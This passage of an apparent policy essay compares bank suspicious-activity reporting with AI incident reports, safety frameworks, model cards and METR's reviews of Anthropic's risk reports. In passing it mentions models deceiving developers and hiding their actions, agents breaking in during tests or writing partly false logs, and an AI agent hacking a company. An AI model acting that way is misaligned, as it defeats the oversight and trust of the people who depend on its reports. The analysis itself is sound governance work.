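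The TD Bank case also offers a rough test of whether a record fine leads other banks to file many more reports. FinCEN called its $1.3 billion share the largest penalty it had ever imposed on a bank. Fiscal 2025 began nine days before the announcement, and SARs rose only from 4.7 million to 4.8 million that year. But one year is a short test, and banks that already report most doubtful cases have few left to add.

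### Do the model's assumptions hold for AI companies?

The argument below extrapolates from Takáts's five assumptions to AI companies. He didn't apply his model to them, and no data on AI incident reports exist yet to test the extrapolation.

**Reports are short.** California's incident form, with its four brief items, fits this assumption of Takáts's model. An official who reads that a model "deceived its developer" can't tell whether the company was alarmed or filed the report as a precaution. But the official can call the company and ask, which FinCEN couldn't do for every SAR. The EU's Code of Practice also requires much longer reports. When there are few companies and their reports are long, each company can explain how worried it is, which greatly reduces the loss of information central to Takáts's model.

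Defensive reporting could also make model cards less useful. Takáts suggested that his model might apply to product warnings and company accounts, where firms fear punishment for what they leave out. He noted that the average annual report of a Fortune 500 company grew from 16 pages in 1950 to 126 in 2000. An AI company's lawyers could similarly add every caveat they can think of to a model card, so that a serious finding about biological weapons appears among dozens of routine ones. SB 53's ban on misleading statements gives them some reason to do so, since an extra warning is unlikely to break it.

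**Penalties are one-sided.** This is true on paper, but admitting its own failure also hurts an AI company, which the model can include as a higher cost of reporting. If a report costs 5 in the worked example instead of 1, the range of useful fines moves up to between about 1,280 and 33,620. A fine of 1,000, which worked before, is now too small to give the company a reason to monitor. Drafting the report with AI would save little, since most of the cost comes from the admission. The fines therefore resemble those in banking, but they are more likely to leave AI incidents unreported than to produce too many reports.

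**The reporter is uncertain.** A bank seldom learns whether its customer is a criminal. An AI company usually knows what its model did, or can find out from the logs, but it may not know what the behaviour means. When a model hides its actions from its developer, SB 53 requires a report only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and engineers can disagree about whether it does. That uncertainty resembles a banker's, and if fines were much larger, it could lead companies to report every odd test result. SB 53's other three reporting categories leave less room for doubt because they depend on deaths, injuries or very large losses.

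**AI companies, like banks, have to monitor before they can report.** Anthropic found its models' break-ins only when it searched its test logs. In Takáts's model, the government also fines banks that fail to monitor, and that fine makes monitoring worthwhile. But SB 53's reporting deadline runs from discovery, so a company that never searched its logs could argue that it had discovered nothing and had no duty to report. In that case, even a very large fine for missed reports would give it no reason to search, and might give it a reason not to. New York's "reasonably believe" standard narrows this gap only for a company that has already seen some evidence. A separate duty to monitor would close it more directly.

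**An AI company's decision not to report may be easier to check afterwards than a bank's.** A bank teller's impression that a customer seemed nervous is soon lost, but an AI company's evidence can last because it consists largely of logs, test results and the model itself. An outside expert could replay an incident and decide whether a reasonable engineer would have reported it. A regulator who could do this could excuse a company that stayed silent in good faith, instead of punishing every missing report alike. Companies would then have less reason to file defensively. This depends on companies keeping the logs, which the state laws don't clearly require. It also depends on the logs being true, and those of OpenAI's agents were partly false.

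The small number of AI developers also gives each one its own reason to report selectively. A bank that files one needless SAR loses no credibility, because the report goes unnoticed among millions. But if one of five AI developers sends the state a trivial report every week, officials will soon know which company it is and take its next report less seriously. This incentive would weaken if legislators extended the reporting duty to the thousands of companies that build products on these models, especially if software wrote their reports at almost no cost.

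## Does anyone read and use the reports?

Banks complain that the government ignores most of the reports they file, while investigators say they rely on those reports in much of their work. Both cite figures, most of them sound. Both can be right because banks are counting the share of reports that get used, while investigators are counting the share of investigations that use them. This matters for AI because a collection of reports can help investigators and still fail as a warning system.

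### How many reports investigators open

The best data concern currency transaction reports, the routine filings on large cash transactions. For its December 2024 study, GAO examined access records for the 167 million that financial institutions filed between fiscal years 2014 and 2023. Law enforcement agencies opened about 9 million of them, or 5.4 percent, through FinCEN's portal during that period. Even among the 2014 reports, which had been available longest, agencies had opened only 7.6 percent by the end of 2023. Some agencies also download the database into their own systems, which the 5.4 percent doesn't cover. GAO included those systems for 2023 alone, and found that agencies opened less than 3 percent of the decade's reports that year.

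These counts can be too high or too low. An officer who downloads 5,000 reports at once is counted as having opened all of them, and the IRS system logs an opening whenever a report loads on a page with other information. But an officer can read the main details in search results without opening a report.

Investigators look at a much larger share of suspicious activity reports (SARs), which makes sense because banks file them only when something seems wrong. According to a 2020 GAO study, FinCEN announced in December 2019 that law enforcement had reviewed at least 60 percent of all SARs. FinCEN's system counts both viewing and downloading as reviews, so some may have been brief or automatic.

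The banking industry's figure is far lower. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey of 19 large banks by their trade group, the Bank Policy Institute, found that the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 SARs. At the banks that track follow-up inquiries from law enforcement, a median of 4 percent of SARs and an average of 0.44 percent of currency reports led to one. In *Testimony of Greg Baer*, Baer told the Senate on the industry's behalf that fewer than 10 percent of SARs led to any follow-up, and that the share was close to zero for some categories.

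Counting follow-up inquiries misses some useful SARs. A detective who needs only a suspect's address, for example, can take it from the SAR without contacting the bank. The 4 percent figure is also a median among the banks that keep records, so it may differ from the share of all SARs that lead to an inquiry.

### How many investigations involve a report

GAO estimated in a 2020 study that 72 percent of people who conducted investigations at six federal agencies between 2015 and 2018 had used Bank Secrecy Act filings, which include both SARs and currency reports. The figure for people working on prosecutions was 44 percent, but officials said that prosecutors often receive bank records without learning that a SAR led to them. The estimates come from a survey of more than 5,000 investigators, analysts and prosecutors, about 57 percent of whom replied.

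GAO found that few currency reports were opened, but in the same study it estimated that 96 percent of the agencies with direct access had used the reports between January 2021 and January 2024, and that 91 percent considered them important.

The criminal investigation branch of the IRS reports that almost 89 percent of its investigations in fiscal 2025 had a filing linked to the main subject, and that 11.7 percent began with one. The 89 percent partly reflects the kind of people the IRS investigates. A restaurant owner who hides income may generate currency reports just by depositing the week's cash, whether or not those reports help the investigation. The IRS also cites a 98 percent conviction rate for cases with filings, but this means little without the rate for cases that had none.

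The link between reports and investigations is weaker at the FBI and varies by type of crime. According to FinCEN, 47.6 percent of active investigations in the bureau's organized-crime drug program were linked to SARs or currency reports in fiscal 2025, compared with 38.8 percent for complex financial crime and 15.1 percent for international terrorism.

FinCEN also surveys the people who search its database, and 91 percent of those who replied in fiscal 2025 found the information valuable. This is the weakest evidence of the group. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found response rates of only 2 to 10 percent for FinCEN's surveys from 2018 to 2022, and officers who find the database useless are probably less likely to reply.

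| Measure | Result | What it counts | Source and its interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency reports opened through FinCEN's portal, 2014–2023 | 5.4% | Reports | GAO, which neither files nor uses them |
| SARs reviewed by law enforcement, as of 2019 | At least 60% | Reports | FinCEN, which runs the database |
| SARs that drew a follow-up inquiry, 2017 | 4% at the median bank | Reports | Bank Policy Institute, whose members pay for the system |
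| Federal investigators who used filings, 2015–2018 | 72% | People | GAO, surveying people who get the reports free |
| IRS investigations with a filing on the main subject, 2025 | Almost 89% | Cases | IRS, which wants to keep the $10,000 threshold |
| IRS investigations that began with a filing, 2025 | 11.7% | Cases | IRS, as above |

### An archive and an alarm

Suppose an archive holds a million reports and the police open 1,000 investigations in a year. In 900 of them, officers find something useful in the archive, reading about 33 reports per case. If no two cases draw on the same report, officers have read about 30,000 reports. Critics could then truthfully say that the police read only 3 percent of the archive, and defenders that it helped in 90 percent of investigations.

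Some investigations use far more than 33 reports. The 37 successful prosecutions that agencies nominated for FinCEN's annual awards in fiscal 2025 drew on 16,172 filings, an average of about 437 each. These were standout cases, so an ordinary case probably uses fewer.

An unopened report may still have been worth filing, because nobody knows beforehand which reports investigators will need. Software may also have searched it. FBI officials told GAO that their software searches every filing and that the bureau emails agents each month about filings that match their open cases.

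But this reasoning could justify collecting almost anything. A better test is how much investigators would lose without a given kind of report, and for currency reports that seems to be less than the 96 percent suggests. GAO estimated that 64 percent of agencies could have worked about as efficiently with SARs instead, and another 26 percent could have used SARs, but less efficiently. Officers also opened reports on some kinds of business much less often than others. In 2023 they opened 1.5 percent of the decade's reports that involved gas stations, where large cash deposits are routine.

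Some critics would abolish the whole system. Anthony's (2026) *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, compares the number of reports filed in fiscal 2025 with the number of IRS investigations that began with one. The 275 is too low even on his own estimate of 2,631 IRS investigations, because 11.7 percent of those, the share that began with a report, is about 308. He seems to have counted only cases that began with a SAR. He also compares reports available to hundreds of agencies with cases at just one.

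Anthony's argument about warrants doesn't depend on that arithmetic. If most filings help only after the police already suspect someone, he says, the police could get the records with a warrant, and innocent customers would keep their privacy. But an officer seeking a warrant has to know which bank to ask, whereas a search of FinCEN's database can reveal an account the officer didn't know about. Usage figures can't settle whether that advantage justifies the loss of privacy from collecting records on millions of innocent people.

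The IRS figures suggest that officers mainly search bank reports once they have a name, and less often use them to start a case. Needless reports do limited harm to these searches. A search for the landscaping firm with the suspicious deposits will find its SAR whether the database holds one million reports or ten million. Needless reports do much more harm when the aim is to start cases, because someone has to notice the one new report in thousands that calls for action.

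AI incident reports are more urgent than currency reports. Legislators may later search them for patterns, but a report that a model has deceived its developer is most useful while the company is still running that model. Two years later, the company may have replaced the model several times. A rate of use that is tolerable for currency reports would therefore be a serious failure for AI incident reports.

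### Why banks hear so little back

A bank could file fewer useless reports if it knew which ones were useless. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that agencies largely don't track their use of the reports, so FinCEN can't give banks a full account of which ones helped. In 2021 Congress ordered the Department of Justice to compile yearly statistics, including how often the reports contributed to arrests and convictions, but none of the agencies the department contacted supplied the figures.

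The agencies had practical reasons. Investigators may go through more than 100 reports in one case, each leading to others, and only some prove useful. No law defines what it means to "use" a report. Prosecutors also commonly leave SARs out of court filings because of the secrecy rules, so the record of a case doesn't show which ones mattered. Justice officials said tracing their use afterwards would cost too much with their current computer systems.

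Some tracking is clearly possible, since the IRS counts investigations that begin with a filing and the Secret Service counts those that use one. The Justice Department was working towards a government-wide database of case outcomes, based on the system its organized-crime drug task forces used. But it shut the task forces down in 2025, according to GAO, and the recommendation to produce such data remains open.

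Few banks get feedback on their reports. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) found that FinCEN and law enforcement agencies gave individual institutions feedback only irregularly, and that relatively few received any. FinCEN also writes to institutions whose reports contributed to cases nominated for its awards. In fiscal 2025, 1,414 institutions had contributed to such cases, out of about 335,000 that file. A bank can learn from a letter of thanks what to keep sending, but not what it could stop sending.

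Banks keep filing defensively because examiners tell them which missing reports are a problem, while the police don't tell them which filed reports were useless. The analyst who filed a SAR on the retired teacher's car sale did so despite believing the bill of sale. If the police had told the bank that such reports never helped them, its managers would have had a reason to let the analyst close the alert.

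In a survey by a credit union trade group, 45 percent of respondents said that they file SARs defensively, according to CUInsight's *NAFCU’s June Economic & CU Monitor focuses on BSA examinations, SAR filings*. They described a tension between satisfying examiners, who judge them by the number of SARs, and sending the police good information. Credit unions would like lighter rules, so they have some reason to emphasise the problem.

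Better feedback would help only if examiners let banks act on it. A bank that knew a type of report was useless would keep filing it if an examiner might criticise the bank for stopping.

### What the work costs

GAO also estimated what 11 US banks and credit unions, which were not a representative sample, spent on complying with the Bank Secrecy Act in 2018. Total costs per institution ranged from about $14,000 to about $21 million. The three smallest institutions spent about 2 percent of their operating expenses on compliance, compared with about 0.6 percent for the three largest.

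A currency report cost between $3 and $12. The average cost of a SAR ranged from about $300 at one bank to about $18,000 at another. Most of the SARs at the bank with the lowest average concerned customers who had split up cash deposits, and staff needed less than two hours for each. The bank with the highest average filed only two SARs, both about possible fraud involving older customers, and spent around 80 hours on each.

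Banks spend little of this money on the reports themselves. GAO found that monitoring transactions and investigating alerts made up, on average, 83 percent of the cost of suspicious-activity reporting, while completing and filing the reports made up 7 percent. One community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts, investigated 60 of them and filed nine reports.

That breakdown may explain a dispute between banks and FinCEN over how long a SAR takes. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* reports that the Bank Policy Institute puts the average at 21.41 hours, while FinCEN estimates 1.98. Both figures could be roughly right if FinCEN counted mainly the paperwork and the banks also counted all the work before it.

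It also helps explain why banks are so tempted to file defensively. By the time an analyst decides whether to file, the bank has paid for most of the work, and filing the report adds little to the cost.

### Who will read the AI reports

California's Office of Emergency Services receives developers' incident reports, their summaries of internal risk and reports from the public through one online portal, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

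The Office is large, but few of its staff do this kind of work. The governor's proposed budget for 2026–27 gives it $3 billion and 1,914 positions, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). About $2.4 billion of that is for grants and disaster funding, and much of the rest pays for emergency management and public safety communications. SB 53's estimated cost, in the low millions of dollars a year, would pay for a small team at most.

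The Office has also struggled to build a digital 911 network. It once expected to finish by 2022, at a five-year cost of $132 million. The state has since spent $456.6 million, and the Office now expects to finish in 2030. It paused the work in late 2024 after dispatch centers had problems, including lost and misrouted calls. The committee's staff wrote that the Office's earlier updates had left out or understated significant challenges. A statewide phone network is much harder to build than a reporting portal, so the delays don't show that the Office will mishandle AI reports. The incomplete updates are more worrying, because the public will depend on the same Office for news of AI incidents.

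The public can't see the incident reports, and even the copies sent to legislators and the governor may be redacted to protect what companies call trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). Hundreds of agencies can search FinCEN's database for their own purposes, so a SAR that one agency overlooks may still help another. If the Office overlooks an AI report, anyone else is less likely to read it.

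The Office also has little power to act on what it reads. Unlike the EU's AI Office, it can't fine a developer or restrict a model. But the AI Office may have more to read, because the Code of Practice requires follow-up reports on each incident. The AI Office also has to fit this work around its other duties under the AI Act.

The White House Accord doesn't make any federal agency responsible for reading incident reports. Unless Congress creates such a duty, federal officials will depend largely on what companies volunteer and what California chooses to forward.

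For now, the shortage of experts is probably a bigger constraint than the number of reports. If an expert needs two weeks to investigate each incident, twenty reports a year would keep one person busy for most of the year. If ten companies each filed a report every week, the state would need about 23 experts, and it would have to compete for them with AI companies that pay far more.

### The flood of software flaws

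Software security shows what can happen when AI multiplies reports that people still have to deal with. A person who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maintainers, who have to reproduce the problem, write a fix, check that the fix doesn't break anything else and release it. AI has sped up the search for flaws more than the rest of this process.

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the number of security flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of the flaws.

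Most of the other 69 are real defects, even if no attacker has used them yet. The exploited share has stayed about the same while the total more than doubled, so the number of exploited flaws has probably more than doubled too. Unlike in the crying wolf effect, the extra reports seem about as serious as the old ones. But maintainers can't be sure which one in 70 an attacker will choose, and they don't have time to fix them all.

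Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its AI has found. VulnCheck counted 217 that the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4 percent were therefore marked as fixed. The true share could be higher, because some of the other reports may be recent and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without the ledger showing it.

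Well-funded companies can fix flaws faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, as Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). But many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers, who can't hire more engineers when the reports pile up.

An AI incident report would often take longer to handle than a report of a software flaw. A maintainer can usually confirm a flaw by running the program, but a state official who reads that a model deceived its developer can't repeat the incident without the model and its logs. California's portal is open to the public as well as to the few large developers, and anyone can now use AI to write a plausible report in seconds. If 10,000 people sent in alarming conversations with chatbots and an official spent 15 minutes on each, the work would take 2,500 hours, more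 than a year of full-time work for one person.

The Office could read developers' reports first. But a company hacked by an AI agent would also have to use the public channel, as Hugging Face might have done in July 2026. Its warning would then wait behind the chatbot conversations.

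## Do safety frameworks, model cards and evaluations change what companies do?

Besides incident reports, AI companies produce safety frameworks, model cards and the evaluations behind them, which concern harm that hasn't happened yet. Detectives search bank reports for leads, but these documents are mainly supposed to change how the companies that write them build and release their models.

Suppose a company's framework promises to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, and to add filters if the score passes a set level. The framework is complete if it names the test, the level and the filters. The company follows it if staff run the test and turn on the filters whenever the score passes that level. The framework changes a decision if the company would otherwise have released the model earlier or without filters. Theories of cosmetic compliance predict that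 companies will write complete frameworks and follow them to the letter without changing any decisions. A thin framework could also change decisions if the company takes it seriously. Completeness is the easiest of the three to study, because anyone can read a published framework.

### What the frameworks commit companies to do

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks for SaferAI, an organization that rates how AI companies manage risk. All 12 had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework. Six other companies, including Mistral AI, had made the same promise but had not published one.

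The researchers used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept in each area, for example as a number of deaths from a biological weapon. A framework scores 0 percent on a criterion it never mentions, 25 percent if it gives limited information and 75 percent if it gives substantial detail. A firm commitment scores higher than wording such as "we may consider". The criteria fall into four areas, each worth a quarter of the total, so Anthropic's scores of 26, 21, 41 and 49 percent give it 34 percent overall.

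That was the highest score, followed by OpenAI's 33 percent. Cohere had the lowest, 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision among the 12 companies for each criterion.

| Area | What the criteria cover | Highest score | Median | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown dangers, and how they could cause harm | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
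| Risk analysis | How much risk is too much, and how to measure it | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and checks that they work | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who can object and who audits | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | | Anthropic, 34% | 18% | 54% |

A company that copied its competitors' best provisions would score three times the median. The median company falls 82 points short of full marks. Immature science can't explain 36 of those points, because they are for things that at least one competitor has already put in writing.

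The frameworks are strongest on procedure. Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50 percent for describing how they decide whether to develop or release a model. But all 12 scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. A reader can often learn how a company will decide, but not what level of risk would make it refuse. None of the 12 promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

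A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a company does little about risk. The researchers read only the frameworks, so a company gets no credit for work it doesn't write down. The benchmark also comes from industries with decades of practice. Scores can just as easily overstate what a company does, because the scoring can't detect when a company sets a danger threshold too high or breaks a promise.

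The choice of what to measure affects the ranking too. Meta scored 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, but AI Lab Watch, which rates a wider range of safety practices, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference partly to hedged wording in Google DeepMind's framework. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

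*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a more pessimistic critique by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reached a similar conclusion about risk tolerance. It found that none of the five frameworks it examined stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards. It compares this with NASA, which often publishes both its estimated chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would halt. All three authors think that superintelligent AI built with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster, so a better document alone would hardly satisfy them, but their criticism that the frameworks lack these numbers doesn't depend on that belief.

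The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes the growth of frameworks as an expansion of industry commitments but notes that most such initiatives remain voluntary. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls the world's risk management frameworks "still immature" and points to "significant evidence gaps".

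### Whether companies keep their promises

xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results, according to Stelling and colleagues. Outsiders could spot this lapse because the missing document was supposed to be public. They would have much more trouble spotting a safeguard that failed inside a company.

Anthropic disclosed a failure of that kind in August 2026. The company uses classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. A blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that the company had previously missed. Anthropic then raised its assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, but still rated it no higher than "low".

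The gap shows that a company can sincerely adopt a safeguard, describe it publicly and still fail to run it properly. Anthropic's policy includes a yearly outside review, but the 2025 version limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Power's objection to audits applies to this kind of review.

SB 53 makes a large developer's published framework binding, but a company can have more than one. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet its legal duties, and Stelling and colleagues judged it less comprehensive than the company's voluntary policy. They add that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. If California can enforce only the Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic could break a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy without risking a fine.

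### A framework that led to stronger safeguards

The best-documented case of a framework changing a decision also comes from Anthropic. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, tied stricter safeguards to capability thresholds. An earlier version of the policy allowed the company to deploy a model if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if it had passed one and the stricter safeguards were in place.

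Anthropic switched on those safeguards, known as ASL-3, for some of its models in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with this standard. The company has an interest in saying its policy worked, and it might have built the classifiers anyway for fear of a scandal. But the account is specific, and it concerns a safeguard that affects what customers can do with the product.

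Other companies made similar choices. According to Bengio and colleagues, several released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This makes it less likely that Anthropic's case was a fluke. But it is unclear how much the frameworks influenced these decisions, because the test results might also have alarmed a company without a framework.

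In these cases the companies still released the models, but the tests changed the conditions of release, at a cost that Anthropic itself calls reasonable. The cases are evidence that a framework can get a company to adopt safeguards it can afford, which is less than the policy originally seemed to promise.

### Promises that loosened as they came closer to binding

Anthropic had described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean the company would pause if it couldn't build the safeguards in time. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published a third version of the policy without that commitment.

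The company gave three main reasons. The first was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either, because a model that answers exam questions may be little help in a laboratory. The company said this uncertainty weakened its case for other companies and governments to act.

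Its second reason was that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and the federal government had not acted on safety as AI grew more capable. The third was that the safeguards it had planned for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited a RAND report that calls the highest level of protection for model weights "currently not possible". According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

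*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organization GovAI, describes another argument for the change. When crossing a threshold would trigger a pause or very costly safeguards, a company has a reason not to declare that it has crossed it. The company may therefore declare it too late, unlike a bank that files too many reports because it fears a fine for missing some. This makes it hard to attach consequences to evaluations, because the person who interprets an ambiguous test result works for the company that would bear them.

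Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors do. It turned the more demanding measures into recommendations for the whole industry. It also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals that Anthropic says are not "hard commitments". Another addition was a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers some unreleased models as well as public ones.

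Critics responded that the company had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders who follow the subject closely took this view, and that some now thought every AI company's safety commitments were worthless.

Williams and Freund viewed the change negatively at first but became more favorable. Since 2023 the policy had contained an escape clause, and a later version widened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund therefore already doubted that the company would pause. They thought it was better for Anthropic to admit this than to keep a promise it would not honor, but they also expected the change to make the release of a dangerous model more likely. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps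 from regulators. They think a Risk Report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and goes ahead anyway would cause less of a reaction.

Anthropic's reasons are credible, and few companies have explained a retreat in such detail. But the company openly dropped the promise before it reached the levels at which keeping it would have been most burdensome. Collman and colleagues had already noticed that Anthropic had removed a commitment to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause.

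xAI's case looks worse. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which it released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. Stelling and colleagues, who report this sequence, found other revisions that weakened commitments without clear justification. If a company keeps no log of its changes, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat.

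SB 53 helps by requiring companies to justify material changes to their safety frameworks, but it doesn't stop them from weakening a promise. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists six versions between September 2023 and April 2026, and another took effect in July.

### What outside reviewers found

Outsiders have learned more about Anthropic from its Risk Reports than they can from framework scores. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, has reviewed several of the company's risk assessments, and its verdicts have varied.

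In March 2026, METR (2026) found that a report on whether the Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage work generally represented its evidence clearly. Two months later, METR was much more critical of Anthropic's argument that the same model posed very little risk of automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. According to METR (2026), the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, but accepted it because evidence that had emerged since the model's release pointed the same way.

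A compliance officer might have passed that report, since it existed, covered the right subject and reached a correct conclusion. A reader needed expertise and access to notice that the conclusion didn't follow from the evidence. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response, so the review probably changed at least the document.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report on behalf of METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

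METR's November reviews examined a more sensitive question, how far AI had sped up Anthropic's own research. The company's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. The private version, which METR read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just under two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that exceeding two overall seemed "plausible".

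METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. At that pace, a company makes 23.6 months of ordinary progress in a year, just short of the 24 months that would count as a doubling. The public version's "less than 2" was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

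The disagreement was narrower than this might suggest. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking that it had not.

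METR also published a broader assessment. Between August and October, Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. METR did not ask for or receive access to the models themselves. Most of the team concluded that by October the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

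METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says its evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic told them it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

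The company's reason for the redactions is plausible, and someone who fears a race between AI developers might even welcome them. Bank examiners also routinely read files that are kept from the public, but they work for an authority that can compel a bank to produce a file and punish it for what the file contains. METR saw what Anthropic agreed to show it and could only publish an opinion.

These reviews do not show that Anthropic is less candid than its competitors. METR could compare the public and private versions only because Anthropic wrote both and shared them. According to Williams and Freund, no other leading AI company published risk reports in this structured way when the third version of the policy came out, so reviewers had nothing comparable to check. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he was sceptical of the reports at first but changed his mind because the August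 report revealed a good deal that the company did not have to disclose, "some of it rather alarming".

### A threshold met, with little attached to it

On November 10, five days after METR published its reviews, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Eight days earlier, the company had written in the same filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

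Under the policy, a doubling counts if the company observes or expects it, if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it, and if the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, had already argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold.

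Acting on expectations lets a company respond earlier, because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time the progress shows up in test results. But it also makes the decision harder to check. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish.

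Under the earlier policy, this level of acceleration would have required Anthropic to adopt safeguards it had never fully defined, or to pause, unless it used the escape clause. The current policy commits Anthropic to pursuing the relevant goals in its Roadmap, which include keeping central records of all critical AI development, using AI to search those records for threats from staff or AI systems, and finding better ways to attack its own safeguards. These are substantial projects, but they were already company goals before the threshold was met. Anthropic says in the filing that it is still "evaluating the implications".

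Supporters of the February revision could point out that the company declared the threshold met, on uncertain evidence, within nine months of removing the pause. The old policy gave it a strong reason to wait. Critics could reply that the company made the declaration easily because so little would follow from it. Both may be right, in which case the revision led to an earlier warning but removed much of what the warning was supposed to trigger. A stock market listing also gives a company reasons to tell investors about a major risk, so the policy may not fully explain the disclosure.

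### Model cards arrive with the decision already made

A model card comes out with the model, so it mostly records decisions the company has already made. It can still influence those decisions if staff know beforehand that they will have to explain them in public. Anthropic says writing its May 2025 report on safeguards, a forerunner of the Risk Reports, improved its understanding of the risks. That benefit is modest, and only the company can observe it.

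Cards also differ so much that they are hard to compare. Stelling and colleagues left them out of their scoring partly because their depth varied even between models from the same company. They did score the frameworks' commitments to publish test results and share them with authorities. Scores ranged from 0 to 77 percent, with Anthropic highest and OpenAI and Microsoft next at 64 percent each. Google DeepMind, which scored 43 percent, aimed to inform governments about certain dangerous models but did not commit to publishing its results. SB 53's disclosure rules should lead to fewer missing cards, but not necessarily fewer uninformative ones.

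Even a careful model card can leave out a risk that lies outside the model it describes. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic said it didn't consider the model to have met the automated-research threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. A day later, the company announced that it had met the threshold. The statements are compatible because the card covered one model and the announcement covered the pace of progress across models, but anyone who read only the card would have missed the more important news.

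The public also gets no model card while a company uses a model only internally. The company may do this for months before release, or never release the model at all, and in the meantime it can use the model to help build its successor. California receives summaries of the risks from internal use, but they are not public.

### How an evaluation becomes a ritual

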